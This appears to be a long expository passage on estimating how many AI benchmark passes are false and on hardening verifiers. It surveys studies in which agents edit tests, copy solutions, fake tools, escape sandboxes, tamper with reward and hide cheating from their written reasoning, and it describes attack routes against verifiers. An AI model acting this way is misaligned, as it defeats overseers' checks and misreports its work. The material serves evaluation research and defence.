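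His remedy is to test any such rule on an input in which nothing runs. Other criteria should also be tested on empty and trivial cases before anyone relies on them.

| Criterion | Trivial cases to try |
|---|---|
| Rubric | A blank document, or the original file returned unchanged |
| Model judge | An empty answer, or a bare claim that the task is complete |
| Formal statement | Zero, the empty list, or assumptions that nothing meets |
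| Test suite or release gate | A program that does nothing, or a run in which every check fails to start |

The rubric for the sales workbook does badly on this test. An untouched workbook fails the first condition because it has no Total column, but it passes the other two. Its other sheets are unchanged, and since there are no totals, it is vacuously true that each one equals the sum of its row. If the three conditions carry equal weight, doing nothing earns two-thirds of the marks. Counting the other two conditions only when the column exists would fix this.

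Benchmarks for AI agents can have the same weakness. Hasanbeig and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yuxuan Zhu and others on flawed agent benchmarks, including ones that can count empty responses as successes. Running an agent that does nothing shows how much of a benchmark's score an agent can get without doing any work. If the do-nothing agent scores 30%, another agent's 35% is much less impressive.

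A test can be right to pass an agent that does nothing. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel an order that has already shipped, which the shop does not allow. The agent should leave the order alone, but an agent that ignores every message would also do that. The benchmark can pair this request with the same request for an order that has not shipped, and give credit only to agents that handle both correctly.

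## Measuring how many passes are false

Mutants, paired answers and empty submissions can show that a criterion passes bad work, but not how much of the work it has passed is bad. Estimating that share requires identifying false passes without relying on the criterion. Researchers who study AI coding agents have found three main ways to do this.

| Method | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
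| Experts review the passing cases | Experts can recognise good work, and their own error rate is known | Faults that a reviewer would not notice by reading |
| Hidden tests check the passing cases again | The hidden tests demand nothing that the task did not | Anything that both sets of tests leave out |
| Researchers set tasks that no honest attempt can pass | Agents behave as they would on ordinary tasks they cannot solve | Passes that are false because of an honest mistake |

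### Review by a project's own maintainers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried expert review in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. Two came from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, which are three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models (GPT-5 and four versions of Claude) released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

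The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and decided whether to merge each patch or ask for changes. They did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

A maintainer who rejects an AI patch might have rejected an equally good human one. To allow for this, METR took the share of each model's attempts that maintainers would merge and divided it by 0.68, so a share of 34% becomes a corrected score of 50%.

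Before the correction, the models' average test score was 34.9 percentage points higher than their average merge rate. After it, the gap was 24.2 points. Both gaps are fractions of all attempts, so they must be divided by the pass rate to get the share of passes that are false. The two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, which the correction raises to about 34% (23/0.68). The false-pass share is therefore about 60% (35/58) without the correction and about 42% (24/58) with it. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even after the correction.

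The correction is a special case of a more general formula. Let s be the share of passing patches that are good, a the chance that a reviewer accepts a good patch, and e the chance that a reviewer accepts a bad one. Then

accepted share = a·s + e·(1 − s), so s = (accepted share − e)/(a − e).

METR's method assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good patches (a = 0.68) and no bad ones (e = 0). The maintainers accepted about 40% of the passing patches, so under these assumptions about 58% of the passing patches were good (s) and 42% were false passes. If maintainers accepted one bad patch in ten, s would be 51% and the false-pass share would be 49%.

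The value of a is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 patches. Its ordinary 95% interval is about 55% to 81%, which would put the false-pass share between 28% and 51%. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, in which case 68% is too high and the corrected figure still overstates the false passes. On the other hand, METR told them that the patches had passed an automated check and asked them to overlook missing tests, which probably made them more lenient.

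### What the tests had left out

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the problem or contained bugs, which means the tests covered too few cases. Others fixed the problem but broke something else that no test covered. A third group worked but was badly written, for example because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which the benchmark's tests don't check.

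Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches that passed the tests varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without working properly. Claude Opus 4 was hardly more likely than 3.7 Sonnet to produce a mergeable patch. Its improvement came mostly from attempts that would earlier have failed the tests but now passed and fell short only on code quality, and these count as full successes in the test score.

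An untidy patch that works is a false pass only if passing is supposed to mean that the patch can be merged without further work. METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable. Even when METR counted patches more than 80% of the way there as successes, the uncorrected gap was 23.8 points, about two-thirds of the original 34.9, so most of the disagreement was about more than finishing touches. The extra tests in SWE-ABS rejected about 20% of passing patches on the same benchmark, but those patches came from the benchmark's highest-ranked agents, and tests can't detect untidy code.

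METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. The 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected valid work on only one of those issues. OpenAI's audit, which concentrated on problems that a model kept failing, found overly strict tests much more often. If METR's assumption is wrong, the models solve more problems than their merge rates suggest, but the false-pass share stays the same because it is calculated only from passes.

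METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. The agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The study also covers only one benchmark and one harness (the software that lets a model read files and run commands), and newer models may do better. The gap seemed to grow by about 10 points a year, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the trend is not statistically significant when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release.

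Anyone can do the same on a smaller scale by having an expert review a random sample of passes. A small sample can miss false passes, though. If 5% of passes are false, a random sample of 30 will contain no false ones about a fifth of the time, since 0.95³⁰ is 0.21.

### Hidden tests that combine features

Expert review is slow, and some programs are too long for anyone to read. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used a second set of tests instead. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a reader for the JSON data format to an operating-system kernel. Their own versions of these two programs were about 1,500 and 110,000 lines long.

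For each task, the agent gets a full description and a set of visible tests, 59 on average, that check features one at a time. Hidden tests, 93 on average, check the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The description requires the features to work together, so the hidden tests add no new requirements, and a reference program passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and call the result the reward hacking gap.

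Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its successive attempts. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with under 10,000 lines of reference code, but 100 points on tasks with over 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The larger gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, though individual results were widely scattered around that trend.

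More attempts did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores. For Codex, OpenAI's agent, the gap was largest when the researchers always kept the version with the best visible score, as expected when selecting on a proxy. But another agent, OpenCode, got better hidden scores with that strategy than with a search that branched out from promising versions.

The share of passes that are false is the fraction of programs passing every visible test that fail at least one hidden test. The average gap between visible and hidden pass rates does not measure this share. Suppose ten programs pass every visible test. If nine of them also pass every hidden test and the tenth passes none, the average gap is 10 points and one pass in ten is false. If each of the ten instead fails a tenth of the hidden tests, the average gap is still 10 points, but all ten passes are false.

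"Reward hacking" is also a doubtful name for what the gap measures. Zhao and colleagues attribute any gap to gaming, reasoning that a program that met the description would pass both sets. But a programmer can test each feature honestly and still make mistakes in combining them. Less capable models had larger gaps, as one would expect if the cause were a lack of skill. At least one program was a clear exploit, a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the visible tests' inputs instead of translating programs. Motive doesn't change the share of false passes, but it matters when deciding what to fix. Scale AI's audit of five agent benchmarks, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), therefore counts deliberate violations separately from passes that are merely unearned.

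A second set of tests helps only if it can catch false passes that the first set misses. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on. They compared three ways of detecting the cheating (hidden tests, a model judge and a check for edited test files) and verified the results by human review. The judge recognised clear cases very well, and the hidden tests added little. Hidden tests also lose their value if developers choose agents by their scores on them, because the tests are then part of the criterion.

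### Tasks that no honest attempt can pass

Researchers can avoid judging the passes by using tasks where every pass is false. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took existing programming tasks and had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the descriptions. If a function should return 4 when given 2, the altered test might require 5. In "one-off" tasks the new expected value replaces the old one, while in "conflicting" tasks the test suite requires both.

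The researchers told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent that passes must therefore have broken its instructions, either by editing the tests or by writing code that treats the tested case specially. For tasks based on SWE-bench, they discarded any altered test that the original patch or an empty patch could pass, which removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

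GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained algorithm problems, it passed only 2.9%. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% under loose instructions but 1% when the researchers told it to stop if it found a flawed test and not to shape its code around that test. Giving agents a way to hand a broken task to a person cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

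Every pass on these tasks is false by design, so the useful figure is the pass rate, which estimates f, the chance that an attempt without the property passes. If f is the same on ordinary tasks, the false-pass formula gives the share of passes that are false on those tasks. Suppose an agent solves 80% of ordinary tasks honestly and passes 54% of the rest by cheating. False passes are then 10.8% of all attempts and 10.8/90.8, or about 12%, of passes.

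But f may well differ on ordinary tasks. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that an agent given a contradictory test may think the task is broken and try to repair it, perhaps openly. A test may also contradict a description because the description is out of date. The instructions in ImpossibleBench reduce this ambiguity because they cover flawed tests, but many real instructions do not.

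Phan and colleagues found that an impossible goal can raise the rate. In an existing chess test, an agent played a powerful chess program and could secretly get help from another one. The prompt asked the agent to show that it could beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do unaided. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that the test was about chess ability "with other players". The share of games in which GPT-6 Astra sought help fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's share fell from 30% to zero. Each rate comes from only 20 games, but the drop for Astra is too large to be chance.

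A comparison of four more recent models also suggests that how often a model cheats depends at least as much on the design of the test as on the model. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 cheated on 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench tasks but on at most 2% of EvilGenie's, so neither result alone is a reliable guide to how these models behave.

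### Planted shortcuts

Each agent task in CheatBench has an expectation of honest work, a clue that leads to a shortcut, and a defined action that counts as cheating. The tasks avoid open contradictions. In one, the agent competes in a tournament to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken. The image file contains a pointer to another file that appears to hold the answer. The agent has cheated if it tries to open that file, but not if it only notices the pointer.

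The overall score is the average across ten categories, including mathematics, writing, office work and software. It ranges from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47% and GPT-6 Sol at 72%. Unlike the others, one category measures how far a model shifts a forecast towards what the user wants to hear.

Cheating rates differ greatly between types of task. GPT-6 Sol cheated in every writing and office task but in none of the 20 software tasks, so a company that uses it only to fix software would learn little from the 72% average. The harness also affects the rate. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's harness to a general one, its average cheating rate, excluding the forecasting category, rose from 42% to 97%.

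A cheating rate can be higher than the share of false passes because it counts behaviour regardless of the result. In most CheatBench tasks, an agent that reads part of another candidate's work, then ignores it and finishes honestly, is still counted as cheating. In some, a failed attempt to cheat also counts. The rate can also be lower than the share of false passes because it leaves out honest mistakes and shortcuts that nobody planted. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had prepared.

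Whether a copied answer is a false pass depends on the property being measured. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test with information it would not have in the realistic setting. A patch copied from the project's own later version may work perfectly. A pass with such a patch can correctly show that the software now works, but it is false if taken to show that the agent can fix such software.

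Some CheatBench tasks are also more like ImpossibleBench than they seem. In a jigsaw task, the agent has to count the pieces by eye, but the checker accepts only a planted number unrelated to the picture. In the office task, the agent can't get the best verdict. The agent isn't supposed to realise this, but its honest work keeps getting rejected, which probably makes cheating more common than it would be with a checker that accepts good work.

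*BAITBENCH* (2026) comes closer to measuring false passes because its judges examine the agent's final submitted solution. It plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as near-duplicate examples shared between the training and test data. In 57% of their verdicts, the judges found that the solution relied on reward hacking. The figure was 82.5% in one family of tasks and 16.3% in another, so here too the average depends heavily on which tasks the researchers included.

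### Cheating under stated rules

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in tests that require a model to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of text. Each test has clear rules and an intended route to the solution. The institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or broke the rules.

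All five models tested tried to cheat: GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. According to NDTV, OpenAI's models were more likely to cheat than Anthropic's, and the shortcuts included guessing, looking up existing solutions, bypassing network restrictions and attacking systems that were not targets.

Asking the models afterwards was an unreliable way to identify false passes. NDTV reports that they often admitted what they had done, but more than half the time did not accept that it was wrong. The institute also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. An estimate based only on admissions or written reasoning would therefore be too low, and someone has to examine what the agent did.

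The rate of attempted cheating differs from the share of passes that are false. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 runs, and that it tries to cheat in 10 runs but gets a pass that way in only 3. Its rate of attempted cheating is 10% (10 of 100 runs), while its false-pass share is 6% (3 of 50 passes). *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an earlier audit of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, which found that 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) had succeeded by finding published solutions or overwriting tests. The paper's own rates include failed attempts to cheat, so they are not comparable with that 3.4%.

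### Why CheatBench and Gray Swan give such different rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks, including reward hacking. It reported the lowest reward hacking rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%, for five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including GPT-6 Astra. On CheatBench, published about three months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had scored 47%.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which cites TechCrunch, gives rates for individual models. The table lists them beside the CheatBench scores, with and without "Don't cheat!" at the end of the prompt. A dash means Phan and colleagues did not report a score with that reminder.

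| Model | CheatBench | CheatBench with "Don't cheat!" | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | – | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 3% | Between 0.7% and 9.5% |
| Claude Fable | 46% (version 5.1) | 13% (version 5.1) | 4.1% (version 5.2) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 59% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | – | 50.9% |

The CheatBench scores look much more like Gray Swan's when the reminder is included. Normally, CheatBench leaves agents to infer much of the expectation of honesty from common sense. Phan and colleagues chose this design because few people list everything an agent must not do, and an explicit ban may signal that someone is checking for the banned behavior.

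Gray Swan's tasks seem to state their limits more clearly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Gray Swan reward-hacking benchmark that is probably the tracker's own test or a close relative. Its tasks let an agent succeed either honestly or by breaking a stated rule, such as by harming a third party or leaving the permitted scope of a security test. If the tracker works the same way, GPT-6 Astra's low rate there is compatible with its 47% on CheatBench, because the model would mostly be obeying stated rules while often ignoring implied ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats often whether the rule is stated or implied.

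The two organisations also define the behaviour differently. Gray Swan describes reward hacking as exploiting weaknesses in an objective or its evaluation to get a good outcome without completing the intended task. On CheatBench, opening the wrong file is often enough to count as cheating. The actions differ in seriousness too, and a model that would look at a rival's essay may still refuse to damage someone else's system.

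The rate of false passes probably also depends on whether the tasks can be solved within the rules. In the tests of Beam, the model never left the permitted scope in five attempts at a security exercise that it could solve within the rules. When it could finish only by breaking out, it did so in four of five attempts. The same model would have a much higher rate on a benchmark with more tasks that can't be solved within the rules.

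The measured rate also depends on how the results are averaged. Beam crossed the line in 17 of 79 attempts across eight scenarios, or 22%. But 44 of the 79 attempts came from one scenario, where it crossed the line only six times. Weighting each scenario equally, as CheatBench does with its categories, raises the rate to 29%.

Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI developers, but says it funds its public ones itself and controls the findings. UA.News reports 25 reward-hacking scenarios for the top-ranked model, GPT-6.2 Astra, few enough that the choice of scenarios could affect the results considerably.

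In both tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated relatively rarely, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 cheated often. Because the tasks are so different, this is good evidence about those three models. The results for OpenAI's Sol models are less consistent. GPT-6 Sol was among the worst on CheatBench, but its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, is in the group that cheated least on Gray Swan's test. The newer version may be more honest, or it may, like Astra, behave much better once it is told the rule. Running both versions on the same tasks, with and without the reminder, would show which explanation is right.

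## Repairing a criterion and testing it again

Once someone has found a false pass, they can repair the criterion in five steps:

1. Decide whether the criterion was too weak to notice bad work, or whether the system found a way round it.
2. Name the condition that the case fails and the criterion leaves out.
3. Make the smallest change that enforces this condition.
4. Check that the original false pass now fails and that known good cases still pass.
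5. Collect fresh attempts, and examine the new passes as strictly as the old ones.

The fresh attempts are the first step to test the repair on cases that the person making it has not already seen. People may be tempted to skip them because the repair seems to work by then.

### A weak criterion or an evasion

Scale AI's audit of agent benchmarks, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, gives every passing run one of three labels. A pass is legitimate if the solution reflects the ability the task was meant to test, and unearned otherwise. An unearned pass is also a violation if the record shows that the agent had a definite way of bypassing the check, chose it knowingly, and used it to affect the grade.

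In one run, an agent that had to write tests for a software project downloaded the project's own version of those tests and copied details from it. The auditors called this a violation. Another agent wrote all seven tests it needed, and they worked, but put them in a new file when the rubric required an existing one. Its pass was unearned, but nothing suggested that the agent was exploiting the grader.

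The two runs need different repairs. A check on the file's location would catch the misplaced tests, although someone should first ask whether the location matters. A stricter check on the tests would not catch the copied ones, since they are probably very good. To stop the copying, someone has to remove the agent's access to the originals.

To label the runs, one language model judged each one and a second challenged its verdict. If the first model had called a pass legitimate, the second looked for a violation, and if it had called the pass unearned, the second looked for weaknesses in the evidence for that verdict. A third model settled disagreements. A pass counted as legitimate unless a judge found evidence against it.

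To check the model judges, two of the auditors independently labelled 39 runs. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 runs and on the exact label in 31. The judges gave the same label in all 31, but these were the runs the auditors found easiest to agree on.

Chance could also account for most of the 34 agreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.25. This implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 83% of the runs, since (0.87 − 0.83)/(1 − 0.83) is roughly 0.25. Chance agreement is that high only when nearly all the runs fall into one group, and the kappa for the exact labels (0.54) implies that this group was the unearned passes. The check is therefore weak evidence about how many false passes the models wrongly call legitimate.

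### Violations on SWE-bench Pro

The audit covered 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. Violation rates were highest on SWE-bench Pro. The table counts tasks that all the earlier models from the same developer had passed. For the newest model, it counts only those tasks that that model also passed.

| Model | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% | 15–38% |
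| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% | 0–4% |

Scale AI's researchers warn against reading these rates as traits of the models. They used existing records and did not equalize the conditions, so some agents may have had access to the internet or to a project's history that others lacked. Most of the fall came from agents no longer copying solutions from that history. They may have become less inclined to look, or the solutions may have become harder to reach. No model's rate was above 13% on the other four benchmarks, which also suggests that opportunity matters a great deal.

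Differences in which tasks were counted explain only about 7 points of the fall. A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, and the task then drops out of the calculation. But Fable 5 also had violations on 24 of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, or 67%.

Pass rates alone would have given a misleading picture of the two models. Of the full set of 70 tasks, Fable 5 passed 52 and Fable 5.1 passed only 36. Without the violations, 13 passes remain for Fable 5 and 32 for Fable 5.1. The newer model looks much worse on a leaderboard, although the judges accepted more than twice as many of its passes. (Fable 5 might have solved some of the other tasks honestly if it had tried.)

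A model with a low violation rate can still have many false passes. GPT-5.1 Codex had only two violations, but another 29 of its 104 passes were unearned, so about 30% of its passes were false.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The most obvious repair is to forbid the bad case, but this often fails in a predictable way. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives Yudkowsky's explanation. If the highest-scoring option is banned, a system that searches for the highest score takes the next highest one. That option is often very similar to the banned one, because the same features make both score well.

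Suppose an AI system has the goal of making people happy, and it scores giving them heroin at 100, giving them cocaine at 99 and telling them jokes at 20. The programmers notice the plan to use heroin and subtract 100 from its score. The system then chooses cocaine, because jokes still score only 20. In Arbital's version of the story, the programmers go on to ban every known drug, and the system starts looking for a new one. When they ban it from giving people any drug, it considers paying someone else to do it, and later running an advertising campaign. After some of these repairs, the system behaves well until it becomes capable enough to find another option.

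Eurisko, a program written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed a fleet for a naval wargame in the early 1980s. Its damaged warships swapped places with ships waiting in the rear. The organisers changed the rules so that swapping took longer. One new loophole was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it would not make the fleet less agile.

The problem arises when a system keeps using the same score to search and there are too many options for anyone to list the bad ones. It does not arise in noughts and crosses, where anyone who bans the centre square can see that no other square is almost the centre. It also goes away if someone can state exactly what they want, as in the sorting example.

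Arbital recommends letting a system choose only from approved kinds of option, rather than from anything not yet banned. An approved list is safer against options nobody thought of, but it also excludes the good ones among them, so it tends to replace false passes with false fails.

In a comment on the entry, Christiano agreed that maximising a goal and banning the bad solutions one by one "looks totally doomed". He took this as a reason not to build such systems, and expected sensible people wouldn't. Yet developers who train agents on test results, and repair the tests each time they find an exploit, are using a quite similar approach.

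### Blocking a route without removing the answer

Scale AI's researchers followed three repairs from start to finish. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the agent's copy of the project included later versions of the code, where the agent found the official solution. The task's settings file also pointed to the solution, but the software that ran the benchmark ignored that entry, so deleting it would have had no effect. Two separate repairs, one by a person and one automated, removed the solution from the project's history. Repeating the agent's recorded commands no longer retrieved it, and new attempts passed without cheating.

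The second task, from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, was to work out a description of a robot from models of its parts. Three AI models had instead downloaded an existing description, each from a different place. Blocking one address would have left the others open, so the researchers cut off internet access altogether. Each model then made three new attempts. Only one of the nine passed, which shows that the task can be solved honestly but had become much harder.

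The third repair looked successful at first. It blocked the recorded route to some protected material, and repeating the recorded commands failed. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the agent's environment, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts. Repeating an old exploit shows only whether that route is closed. The agent's goal was to get the information by any route, so it took the nearest one still open.

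After the researchers removed the extra copy, two models made further attempts. None reached the protected material, and one passed honestly. This is encouraging but not conclusive. If another leak remained and each attempt had a one-in-seven chance of finding it, eight attempts would all miss it 29% of the time, since (6/7)⁸ ≈ 0.29. The three repairs show that repeating an old exploit can give false reassurance, but they are too few to show how often it does.

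### An attacker, a fixer and a solver

Repairing tasks by hand is slow, and many need it. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass 1,968 tasks without solving them. The models worked on a computer through typed commands and could not see the verifiers' code. They succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. On one of these, they found three ways to pass: faking the software they had to install, faking a running program, and faking the tool that reports the result. A repair that blocks only one of these leaves the other two open.

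Zhong and colleagues automated the repairs with a loop of three roles:

- An attacker tries to pass the task without solving it.
- A fixer changes the verifier so that it rejects the attack.
- A solver attempts the task honestly. The change stays only if the solver passes.

The attacker then targets the repaired verifier. The loop ends when the attacker has failed three times in one round or the rounds run out. Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, played both attacker and fixer and was allowed to read the verifier's code. Stronger models that could not read the code then tested the results.

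On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro carry out attacks that others had published. Its success rate fell from 62% to 0%. They measured this on a single task, although the other tasks at the same level share its verifier. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, whose verifiers vary much more, the success rate of published attacks fell only from 50% to 39%. The success rate of attacks the model devised itself fell further, from 39% to 17%.

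Some verifiers cannot be repaired. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Because the result looks the same as ordinary deletion from inside the test environment, no check of the final state can verify the overwriting, and the task itself has to change.

The KernelBench experiment also showed, by accident, why the loop needs a solver. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues checked each repair against one known solution instead of having a model solve the task. That solution did not submit code in the standard way shown in the task's instructions, so it still passed when the fixer blocked the standard method along with the attacks. By the last round, the verifier rejected every attack in the test and every honest solution.

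The researchers then had a model loosen the rules that were too strict. The loosened verifier, which produced the 0% figure, accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and still rejected every attack. The verifier from round five had also rejected every attack that Gemini devised for itself, but after the same loosening it passed 61% of them, because much of its apparent strength had come from rejecting everything.

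On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%, even though a model acted as the solver. In one task, the fixer added a check on an intermediate calculation, and the check rejected some valid solutions that used a slightly different method. A single honest pass shows that the task is still possible, but other valid solutions may no longer pass.

### Repairing once or repeatedly

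Zeng, Zhong and colleagues addressed several of these weaknesses in an October 2026 follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first moved each verifier into a separate environment and copied across only the files that the task was supposed to produce, which is an approved list of the kind that Arbital recommends. They then ran the loop and accepted a repair only if it passed three checks: a reviewer had to confirm that the task's requirements had not changed, known good solutions had to pass, and a solver had to succeed without seeing the verifier or any earlier solution.

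The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed across 102 Terminal Bench tasks. A weaker model made the repairs, and Claude Opus 5 made the attempts.

| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts | Attacks with no help | Attacks using published methods | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separate verifier | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
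| Separate verifier, one repair | 93.8 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
| Separate verifier, repeated repairs | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| Repeated repairs without the three checks | 71.2 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 57.5 |

The single repair used up to 15 successful attacks, all collected before the fixer changed anything. Repeated repairs worked better because each new attack was on the latest version. In one task, the attacker tampered with a tool that the verifier used to compare results. The fixer replaced the tool, the attacker tampered with the replacement, and the fixer then built the comparison into the verifier itself. The single repair left the original tool in place, and all three of Opus 5's test attacks on that version succeeded, while none of its three attacks on the repeatedly repaired version succeeded.

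Omitting the checks made attacks a little harder but lowered the success rate of honest solvers by 20 points. A solver's new attempt also exposed a mistake in one proposed repair, which accepted all 11 known good solutions but excluded a file that the new honest solution needed. The fixer then put the file back on the approved list.

An attacker who can read the verifier's code still succeeds in 63% of attempts, so these verifiers are far from safe. Zeng and colleagues also revise the count of vulnerable tasks from 323 out of 1,968 to 409 out of 1,860, or 22%, although the number of successful attacks is still 3,632. The difference lies entirely in the Terminal Bench family of benchmarks, which overlap, so it may come from how the researchers counted duplicates.

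### What rewarded false passes do to a model

A false pass on a benchmark produces a misleading score, and in training it also rewards whatever the model did to pass. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in training later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with models that anyone can download, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

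Researchers trained four models on programming problems with three built-in ways to pass without a solution. In one version, the prompt described these shortcuts and told the models not to use them. All four learned to use them anyway under most training settings. The researchers then tested the models for other bad behaviour, such as framing a colleague or disrupting a monitoring system.

Golechha and colleagues conclude that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour but did not do so consistently. After training, one model with 32 billion parameters framed a colleague in 27% of trials, but its average across all the tests was only 6.4%. In another version, where the models learned about the shortcuts from invented documents instead of from the prompt, one small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials. The comparison model, trained the same way but with the shortcuts disabled, also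 got somewhat worse, so it is less clear how much the rewarded shortcuts contributed. For two of the four models, reading the documents raised the misbehaviour score before reward training began.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which the company trained a model on 80 of its real training environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated systems belonging to other organisations. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The model had not behaved nearly as badly before this training, which is good evidence that the training caused the change. But Anthropic had picked these environments for their flaws, so a few flawed environments among many sound ones could have a much smaller effect.

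Repairing a criterion does not undo what a model has already learned. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. The company changed the environments, discarded three days of training, and resumed from an earlier version of the model. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments, and put the flagged ones back only after repair. Some flawed environments still stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

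### Keeping some near misses back

A set of near misses is a good test of a criterion the first time the set is used. If people then repair the criterion until it rejects every case in the set, it will score perfectly even if other gaps remain. The score is a proxy for the absence of gaps, and people chose the repairs to raise that score.

Zeng and colleagues' results show how testing against a fixed set of attacks can become misleading. On the original tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 88% of attacks when given published methods and 44% with no help. After the researchers separated the verifiers, the published methods worked 3.9% of the time, but Sol's own attacks still worked 20% of the time, and 90% when it could read the verifier's code. Someone who tested only the published methods would have thought the problem was almost solved. The researchers had not used those methods to design the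 separation. Repairs aimed at a known set of attacks would probably make that set misleading sooner.

Tests of AI systems can become less informative in the same way. After its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic said its checks before release had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. This is a sensible repair, but if developers adjust their training until models pass these tests, a pass will become weaker evidence about situations the tests don't cover. OpenAI describes a further risk, that a model may form a picture of what its grader rewards and act on it. Such a model might behave well only in situations that resemble a known test.

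The remedy, as with hidden tests, is to keep some cases away from whoever makes the repairs. Suppose someone has 40 near misses, uses 30 to repair a criterion and keeps 10 back. If the repaired criterion rejects all 30 but passes 3 of the other 10, the repairs were too narrow. Rejecting all 10 would be reassuring but limited evidence, because a criterion that passes 26% of such cases would still reject all 10 about 5% of the time. To rule out a pass rate above 5% with the same confidence, the criterion would have to reject all of about 60 held-back cases.

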